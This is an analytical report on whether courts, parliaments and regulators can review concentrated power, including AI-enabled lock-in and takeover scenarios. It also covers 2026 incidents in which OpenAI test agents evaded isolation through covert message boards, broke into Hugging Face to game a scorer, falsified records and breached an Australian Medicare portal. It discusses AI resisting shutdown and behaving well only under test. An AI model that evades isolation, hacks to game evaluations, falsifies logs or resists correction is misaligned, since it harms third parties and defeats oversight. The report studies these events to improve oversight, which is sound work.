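METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. It defines length as the time skilled people need, and uses mostly software tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) give a doubling time of about four months. The institute's figure is for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

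If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold (2⁶) during a two-year term of the US House of Representatives. If AI could do an hour's work at the start of the term, it could do eight full working days' work by the end. The table applies the same arithmetic to other calendars. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

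| Review | Time | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Constitutional Court removes Yoon | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| A Roman dictator's term runs out | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| A South Korean court sentences Yoon for insurrection | 14 months | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| The US House of Representatives faces election | 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
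| Norway's parliament faces election | 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

These figures measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, not political or military power. Being able to write software for a week without help does not give a system control of soldiers, and a 64-fold increase in task length does not make a government 64 times as strong.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Ramez Naam (September 2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, and the philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The newest measurements are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR said that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, and its estimate for one model,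 Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours". The four-year row therefore deserves little weight.

Even a much slower trend would be awkward for reviewers. A parliament that grants a power over AI for two years has to judge that power by what AI can do on the day of the vote, but the technology may be different by the renewal date. The controller, meanwhile, can use the systems as they improve. According to the Forethought report on coups, advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At a month a day, a controller's AI advisers could do 61 years of thinking about how to survive an election two years away.

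Review can be quick, however. South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law in 157 minutes, and South Africa's constitution requires a vote within 21 days. A legislature that expects rapid change can set shorter deadlines. A criminal trial is harder to shorten because it needs evidence and appeals, so rapid AI progress makes timely review harder for courts than for parliaments.

### Whether a successor could still undo anything

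In Hungary, a two-thirds majority was enough to start dismantling what Fidesz had entrenched. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make entrenchment last far longer. They claim that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that no later actor could change for a very long time. They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution.

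The institution would first have to preserve its founders' goals. Written constitutions do this badly, because nobody can ask founders who have died how a clause applies to a new case. The founders of an AI-run institution could store their goals in a digital mind that understood them well enough to answer such questions, and could keep several copies to protect it from damage. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies and less than once in two billion with eleven. The copies would have to be far apart so that a single disaster, such as an earthquake, could not destroy them all.

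The institution's AI systems would then have to keep the same goals. This is harder, because systems that act in the world keep learning, which might change their goals. The paper suggests that the institution restart a fresh copy of the original whenever an important question comes up, brief several copies differently and compare their answers. Less informed copies could supervise more experienced ones. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, compares consulting a restarted copy to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the constitution means.

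Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The paper assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could afford to watch everybody. In 2022, renting computing power that the paper considers similar to a human brain's cost about ten dollars an hour, or nearly 88,000 dollars a year for each person under constant watch. The paper reports that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Ten years at those rates would reduce the annual cost per person to between about 300 and 15,000 dollars.

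A world government with a loyal AI workforce would remove the usual ways a successor comes to power, which matters for later review. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders also die, and the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop the people who control them from ageing too. Coups and revolutions succeed when essential supporters defect or stand aside, and a loyal AI workforce would do neither.

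The authors consider their arguments about preserving goals and defeating enemies solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be made to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, because nobody has yet solved this problem, known as alignment. They point out that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easy version of it, because the institution could use AI no cleverer than people, take its time, and ban rival systems. They are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since a regime that wanted only to last could give up growth and new technology altogether.

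In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would not last forever, because it would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. The difference between a billion years and forever does not matter to a parliament, since a regime that lasted two centuries would already outlast everyone who might have reviewed its founders.

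The assumption of dominance matters more, because the argument starts with a controller who is already dominant. MacAskill describes how a weaker controller might become dominant. If the leaders of a world government could secure their power for only ten years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the leaders can keep power indefinitely depends on whether each stage makes the next one safer for them. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every stage, the chance that they still rule after ten stages, more than 10,000 years on, is 35 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If each stage instead halves the risk, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, their chance of ruling indefinitely is about 81 per cent. In that case, a little over half of their total risk of losing power comes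 in the first ten years, so the first reviewers have a better chance of removing them than all the later ones combined.

MacAskill considers a more abrupt route to concentrated control in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he presents as unfinished work. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the system will ultimately follow, probably those of its own governing board. If AGI then quickly improves itself far beyond human ability, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project then "determines what happens next for the world". It might choose to hand power back to governments, but any later review of the project would need its consent.

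This account also assumes that alignment succeeds and that progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. MacAskill says that nobody knows whether progress will be like this, and he lists an uneventful outcome as possible, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. He thinks a private company is the least likely candidate to become a world government, because its own state has far more force at the start and can take it over. Other countries might stop a government's project by threatening war or by withholding equipment for making computer chips. These are all simultaneous checks, and they have to work while competitors can still catch up.

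### Reviewers who cannot follow the reasons

Even reviewers who survive and have time may be unable to judge what they are reviewing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that every theory of accountable government assumes that the people who govern and the people who oversee them have roughly similar minds. Nobody stated this assumption because it has always been true.

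He starts with cases where the gap is moderate. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but with a few economists on their staff they can see whether inflation is on target, judge the bankers' testimony and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself poorly may still have to answer to a committee, and a government can still choose its next governor. When the overseers can no longer judge the bank's performance for themselves, all of these checks fail at once, because each depends on that ability. The three independent vetoes in the earlier example let through one bad decision in eight, but they would let through one in two if they all depended on one judgment that is wrong half the time.

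Rost gives two reasons why a reviewer might not understand a decision. The decision may be opaque, as when a company keeps its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program that estimated the risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the workings a trade secret. The program was a simple statistical model that anyone with access could have followed. A decision may also be incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow the reasoning even with full access. Better tools for reading AI systems could make opaque decisions understandable, but not incomprehensible ones.

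Patients can judge a surgeon by results without understanding the surgeon's reasons, but reviewers may be unable to judge a far more capable agent this way. Rost argues that such an agent may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures its judges will use. Deciding whether a measure is good may then require the ability that the judges lack.

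Rost's argument can be criticized as circular. He takes his standards from democratic theory, which requires that citizens can follow and contest decisions, and applies them to an agent he defines as beyond their understanding, so the agent could hardly pass. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that a failure may reveal a gap in the theory instead of a fault in the agent. The first reply is weak, since a test can be fair to central banks and still be impossible for a superhuman system to pass. The second is better, and it leaves open whether a different theory could justify the system's authority.

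Rost writes about AI systems that hold authority themselves, and much of his argument does not apply to a human controller who uses AI. Reviewers don't need superhuman ability to see that a president has cancelled an election or locked up his opponents. But they would struggle with acts that can only be understood through technical details, such as a hidden loyalty in a model or a subtle flaw in vote-counting software. A controller with capable advisers would have good reason to prefer such acts. In Fearon's analysis, citizens also cannot rally against them, because nobody sees them happen.

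### AI on the reviewers' side

Judges have been reviewing decisions they do not fully understand for more than a century, and AI might help them do it better. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces this difficulty in American law to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Relying on experts made government more capable but harder to understand, and its overseers increasingly checked whether officials had followed the right procedure instead of whether their decisions were right.

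Procedure itself then became a burden. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Caputo expects AI to put technical material into plain terms, bring out the assumptions behind a decision and let courts, legislators and citizens question enormous records at much lower cost. He thinks existing systems could do much of this, given testing and legal safeguards. He considers it more speculative that AI could verify whether an agency's decision was correct.

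AI that can read large volumes of evidence would help most where the evidence exists but there is too much for people to review. South Korean prosecutors, who have 43 martial law cases, would benefit. It would not have helped the justices in Korematsu's case, because the government had kept the decisive documents from them. Caputo also describes how, on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. American overseers may therefore gain better tools for questioning officials while those officials become less free to disagree with the president.

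AI staff could leave better evidence than human staff. A system can log every instruction it receives, whereas Yoon's officials had to remember what he told them. Investigators could also keep a copy of the system that carried out an order, give it the same order again and see what it does, which no court can do with a general. These records help a later reviewer if someone other than the controller has a copy, but a controller who holds the only logs can delete them, just as Yoon destroyed the false martial law document he had made, or never turn logging on.

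Several of the earlier failures came from promises that nobody could enforce. Pinochet's amnesty did not bind a British court, and an army that expects to lose the next election cannot trust the winners to look after it. The Forethought paper on lock-in suggests that parties who distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and give them the means to enforce it. MacAskill describes AI enforcing treaties between countries in the same way, provided each side could verify what the other's systems were built to do. With that kind of enforcement, a departing ruler might trust an amnesty, and a defeated party might trust that the next election will take place.

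The same technology could also keep change possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways it endorses, such as by voting. An army of AI systems that stopped obeying a president on the day his term ended would raise *s* more than any constitutional court has. But an agreement that nobody can break also binds people who were not there when it was made. Jefferson thought a generation could decently bind the next for at most 19 years.

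To limit this danger, the founders could make the first agreement short. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a convention of all countries with one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The convention could adopt a one-year constitution, then renegotiate. He intends this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, in which people use a short time to reflect to gain more. Jacob Watts, a commenter, replied that a series of ever longer agreements could also be a gradual slide into lock-in. The outcome depends on who decides each renewal, and under the US National Emergencies Act the president makes that decision himself.

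### What decides between the two pictures

A controller's advantage comes from the gap between his AI and everyone else's, which depends on both the speed of AI progress and the delay before others get access. If reviewers can use only systems m months behind his, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every k months, his systems can complete tasks 2^(m/k) times as long as theirs can. With a six-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the ratio is 2.8. If progress sped up so that the length doubled every month, the same delay would produce a ratio of 64. With no delay, the ratio would be 1 at any speed of progress.

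Either slow progress or equal access therefore protects reviewers. The danger arises when one organisation progresses rapidly and shares nothing. The coup report predicts that access will narrow as training costs rise and AI takes over the research. Access would narrow further if a government, for security reasons, gathered all development into a single project.

Better tools also do little for reviewers whom the controller can remove. This table extends the earlier deterrence examples, again with invented probabilities, a four-year delay and δ = 0.9.

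| Situation | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| All four chances 0.8, without AI | 3.7 × G |
| AI helps reviewers, raising d, a and e to 0.95 | 2.2 × G |
| AI also guarantees the next election, raising s to 0.95 | 1.9 × G |
| AI helps reviewers, but the controller cuts s to 0.1 | 18 × G |
| The controller cuts s to 0.1 and removes most witnesses, cutting d to 0.2 | 119 × G |

Caputo's kind of AI makes the second row better than the first. Countries whose elections and courts are safe would gain a good deal from it in ordinary cases of corruption and bad administration. The lower rows depend on things no reading tool affects, above all whether armed AI systems obey the law or one person. If people settle that before they deploy such systems, a later court has some basis for acting. After deployment, the only people able to change the arrangement may be those who benefit from it.

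### When the controller is an AI system

Rost imagines an AI system that holds public authority and is far more capable than any human institution. Its mandate is limited, for example to checking compliance with a treaty, and human bodies can override it and must periodically reauthorise it. The reauthorisation works like a sunset clause and has the same weakness as the Roman dictatorship, because it depends on the system stopping when its term ends.

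Courts could order an AI system's operators to shut it down or retrain it, though they cannot imprison or disgrace the system itself. If the system has goals that a shutdown would frustrate, the threat of one gives it a reason to resist, just as the prospect of a trial gives a guilty ruler a reason to stay in office. Safety researchers use the word corrigibility for a system's readiness to accept correction despite such reasons. Rost sees three ways to get it. The makers might give the system the right values or build it so that it cannot resist however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated either in a highly capable system. The system might also be too weak to resist, which contradicts the premise that it is highly capable. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that a capable system might decide for itself that keeping human trust serves its purposes.

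The mandate would also tend to grow. A legislature that sees the system do one job well has good reason to give it another, and each transfer would be lawful. After enough transfers, a vote against renewal would mean giving up services that no human officials still knew how to provide. The legislature would then find it very hard to refuse renewal, even though it kept the right to do so.

Reviewers could test copies of an AI system in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any power, which no reviewer of a human ruler has been able to do. But a system that recognised the tests might behave well only while they lasted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if developers fail to solve alignment and keep building more capable systems, people could lose power permanently. A person who had used such systems to seize power might be among the first to lose it.

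## Later reviews of AI developers so far

Courts, public authorities and outside researchers have already reviewed some decisions and accidents at the companies that build highly capable AI. Most of these reviews concern OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the most recent also cover its rival Anthropic. None of these developers had the overwhelming control that this report considers. OpenAI could not dismiss a judge, cancel an election, or stop another company from announcing that someone had broken into its systems, so these cases are an easy test of later review. A form of review that failed against OpenAI would probably fail against a controller who could remove his reviewers, but a success against OpenAI is much weaker evidence that the same review would work against such a controller.

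### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when the organisation created a for-profit arm in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him kept a seat.

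OpenAI's board thought it knew enough to decide against Altman, but the people the company depended on would not accept the decision. Their resistance defeated the reviewers, whereas in South Korea the reluctance of soldiers had helped parliament stop a president. The staff were not necessarily wrong, since the board had told them very little about what Altman had done, though many also stood to lose money if a planned share sale fell through.

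The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed the former directors and other witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, 112 days after the dismissal, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about safety or finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman regained a seat on the board, which also added three new directors, adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline.

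WilmerHale had better access than most of the later reviewers. However, its client was a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have only the client's summary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

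### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have held shares but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan.

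Both offices questioned the company for most of a year, largely in private. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and on 28 October it completed a revised restructuring. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes months of tense exchanges with the California office and reports that the nonprofit's stake was worth 130 billion dollars at the time. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors are barred from considering shareholders' returns when they decide safety questions. The company must also notify the attorneys general of important changes to its governance.

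The state attorneys general's review led to more changes than any other in OpenAI's history, and it was closer to a simultaneous check than a later one. To complete the deal, OpenAI needed to know that neither state would sue, so the attorneys general could bargain with the company before the deal closed.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

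On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the deadlines as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he understood what was happening only in 2023, but the jury found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. As a result, no court has decided whether Altman and Brockman did anything unlawful. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist reports that a separate antitrust question remained open.

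The trial produced far more public evidence than the WilmerHale inquiry. It made public hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's diaries. But this evidence came out after the deadline for suing, so it could not help the claim. Time limits are reasonable for ordinary disputes, because memories fade and people need to rely on settled arrangements. But they also give later review another way to fail, because a reviewer may start too late. A public official may have longer than a private donor. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a claim, but he had already accepted the restructuring.

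Musk also runs a competing AI company, xAI. Madison would have accepted this, since he wanted officials to have selfish reasons to resist one another, and a rival has a strong motive to look for wrongdoing. But the rivalry let OpenAI's lawyers present the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor. If Musk had won, the judge would have had to decide whether to break up a company valued at $852 billion, many of whose investors had no part in the dispute. Poland's government faces a similar difficulty because people rely on divorces and bankruptcies that courts have already granted.

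### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve as instructed. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

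OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face at the time. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Because the victim discovered the break-in before the developer did, the review might have started much later or not at all if the agents had attacked an organisation with weaker monitoring.

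Two sets of reviewers reported on 26 August, 44 days after the attack's peak ended. OpenAI published a 37-page account of its own investigation. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a longer analysis based on six days at OpenAI's offices, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

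OpenAI granted that access and set its terms on 29 July. It chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. It also agreed seven questions with them, mostly about what the agents did and why. The analysis could not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to its security, the quality of its own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and its other comments led the researchers to change some of the emphasis and tone. They state that, apart from what they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about 400,000 dollars by their estimate.

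OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents had written to themselves. The first visit was planned for two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps, and they revised their analysis substantially both times. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have a worse account.

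METR has also set out what a thorough outside inquiry into an AI system's misbehaviour would need, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The terms at OpenAI did not meet these requirements.

| What a thorough inquiry needs | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95 per cent |
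| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed questions |

The investigation also bears on the hope that AI will leave better evidence than human subordinates do. The researchers could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, but they could not give the main model the same order again, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use that model either. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, and as far as the researchers could tell, these were all small tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, but the same technique could deceive a human reviewer.

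Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also say they could not have done the work in the time without AI. A reviewer who depends on tools made by the organisation under review has a problem similar to capture, even if nobody intends it.

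A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees and publishes its own conclusions. Wijk and colleagues consider their access an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since no law required OpenAI to give anyone access, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

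OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring of agents, including their written reasoning, and strengthened the barriers between test environments and the internet. It also admitted that it could have responded faster to early signals. No outsider has published a test of these changes, and the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to assess them. Forlini notes that OpenAI's account left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside researchers' review added a general description of them.

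### The Australian Medicare files

Another OpenAI agent had broken into a government system before the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June 2026, Californian time, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks later. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

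The Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The table uses Australian dates, mostly taken from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
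| 1 September | Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach | 92 |
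| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents | 157 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that the company was criticized for not raising the breach when Altman met Marles, nine days before the email. But the government then took nine days to tell the prime minister, partly because staff checked that inbox only once a day.

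Australian officials also had reasons to keep the matter quiet. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. But an adviser to the responsible minister suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This is a small example of the deterrent effect of later questions, and it worked on officials who could not prevent parliament from asking them.

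*Australia summons OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs after rogue AI agent breach* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late September an Australian Senate inquiry called Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear. A parliament has little power over witnesses who stay abroad. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon admitted that the company should have told those affected much earlier. When a member of parliament asked whether AI had written the notification email, he said he did not think so but promised to check. Guardian Australia later reported that AI had written parts of it.

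The breach has changed Australian policy more than the hearing did. A rapid government review recommended that AI companies report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and that a new regulator evaluate models independently and impose penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted every recommendation and plans to legislate in 2027. Until then, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

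### Regulators with the power to demand documents

On 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A day earlier, technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord on regulating themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not accused either company of breaking the law or announced any legal action.

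The FTC can demand the records that METR and Redwood had to request. But it depends on the president, who has been free to dismiss its commissioners since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead an AI task force that President Trump created. In September, Ferguson told Reuters that logs showed the AI systems had been following instructions and had not acted on their own. That conclusion is early, since the agency is still collecting evidence.

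The investigation also covers METR. The FTC may want only the records METR holds, but outside researchers who expect a federal demand for documents may hesitate to investigate the next incident.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations during testing. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers.

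The Commission does not depend on any American official, so the companies cannot escape it by winning favour in Washington. Its case may still be hard to make. The act exempts some research, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk. The attacks also happened a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

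### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Members of the US Congress tried to review the same incidents in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that 51 House Democrats signed two letters asking the companies how their agents had escaped from test environments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, mentions one question about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not make anyone answer. Only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could have brought the chief executives in to testify.

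The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027, 174 days after the Hugging Face attack ended. The new Congress is a successor body whose committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Lawyer up’* that subpoenas do not need the president's signature and can reach private companies and individuals.

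Several incoming leaders have mentioned AI developers. Representative Greg Casar wants AI company chief executives to testify under oath, according to Barrientos's *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the House science committee, wants to work on responsible regulation of AI. The National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* lists these signals and predicts that committees will ask about safety incidents, model testing and who is liable for harm caused by models.

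AI safety will have to compete with other subjects for lawmakers' attention. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House oversight committee, has put corruption in the Trump administration and the president's family businesses first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements, and the newest ones mostly concern Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers need. Nvidia's board had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while lawmakers were asking about the company's compliance with export controls. Senior Republicans also demanded answers, so this inquiry may be easier to sustain than one that only Democrats want.

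People can also defy a subpoena. Congress can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which the president controls, decides whether to prosecute. Committees can sue in civil court, but that may take longer than the two years they have. The Legal 500's *Democrats Win Big* (2026) describes two newer obstacles. In July 2026 a federal appeals court wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep ordinary legal privileges, such as confidentiality with their lawyers. In August the Justice Department concluded that the president's own privilege can cover his confidential conversations with people outside the government. If an AI company had advised the president on official business, he might therefore try to keep their messages from Congress.

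Most companies will probably cooperate, because defying Congress is riskier for a private business than for a government department. The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that investigators will turn to companies if the administration refuses to hand over documents. But much of the questioning may take place in private, in transcribed interviews that witnesses attend voluntarily.

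Congress has much more power to investigate AI developers than to regulate them. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting minimum safety standards for advanced models, but Trump has threatened to veto everything a Democratic Congress passes. An override takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes. NBC estimated on election night that the Democrats would have about 248 seats, 42 short. The new majority could withhold money from the government or refuse to pass Trump's bills, but neither would bind an AI company. Any new federal rule on AI developers before 2029 will probably need his signature.

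### Access and delay compared

The reviewers who reported fastest could not compel evidence, and the ones with legal powers have generally taken longer.

| Review | Time after the event | Power to compel evidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale on Altman's dismissal | 112 days | None | Altman rejoins the board, with some new governance rules |
| Attorneys general on the restructuring | Before it took effect | Yes | The nonprofit keeps control |
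| Jury in Musk's lawsuit | 7 years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm | Yes | Claims dismissed as too late |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | 44 days | None | A public account of what the agents did |
| Australian parliament on Medicare | 109 days | Yes, within Australia | An admission of delay |
| FTC on AI agents' misbehaviour | 93 days from Hugging Face to the first demands | Yes | None announced |
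| New Congress | 174 days from Hugging Face to its first day | Yes | Not yet begun |

Compelling a company to disclose information usually takes time because someone has to open a case, draft demands and argue about privilege. A company that invites reviewers in can skip those steps, but it can also decide what they don't see. The attorneys general avoided this trade-off because they could block the deal, which gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate before it went ahead.

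### Duties that will require later review

Several laws now require AI developers to give reviewers information without waiting for a scandal or an invitation.

| Law | Start date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | 1 January 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of annual sales |
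| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Audits from 2028 | Regular audits of developers |

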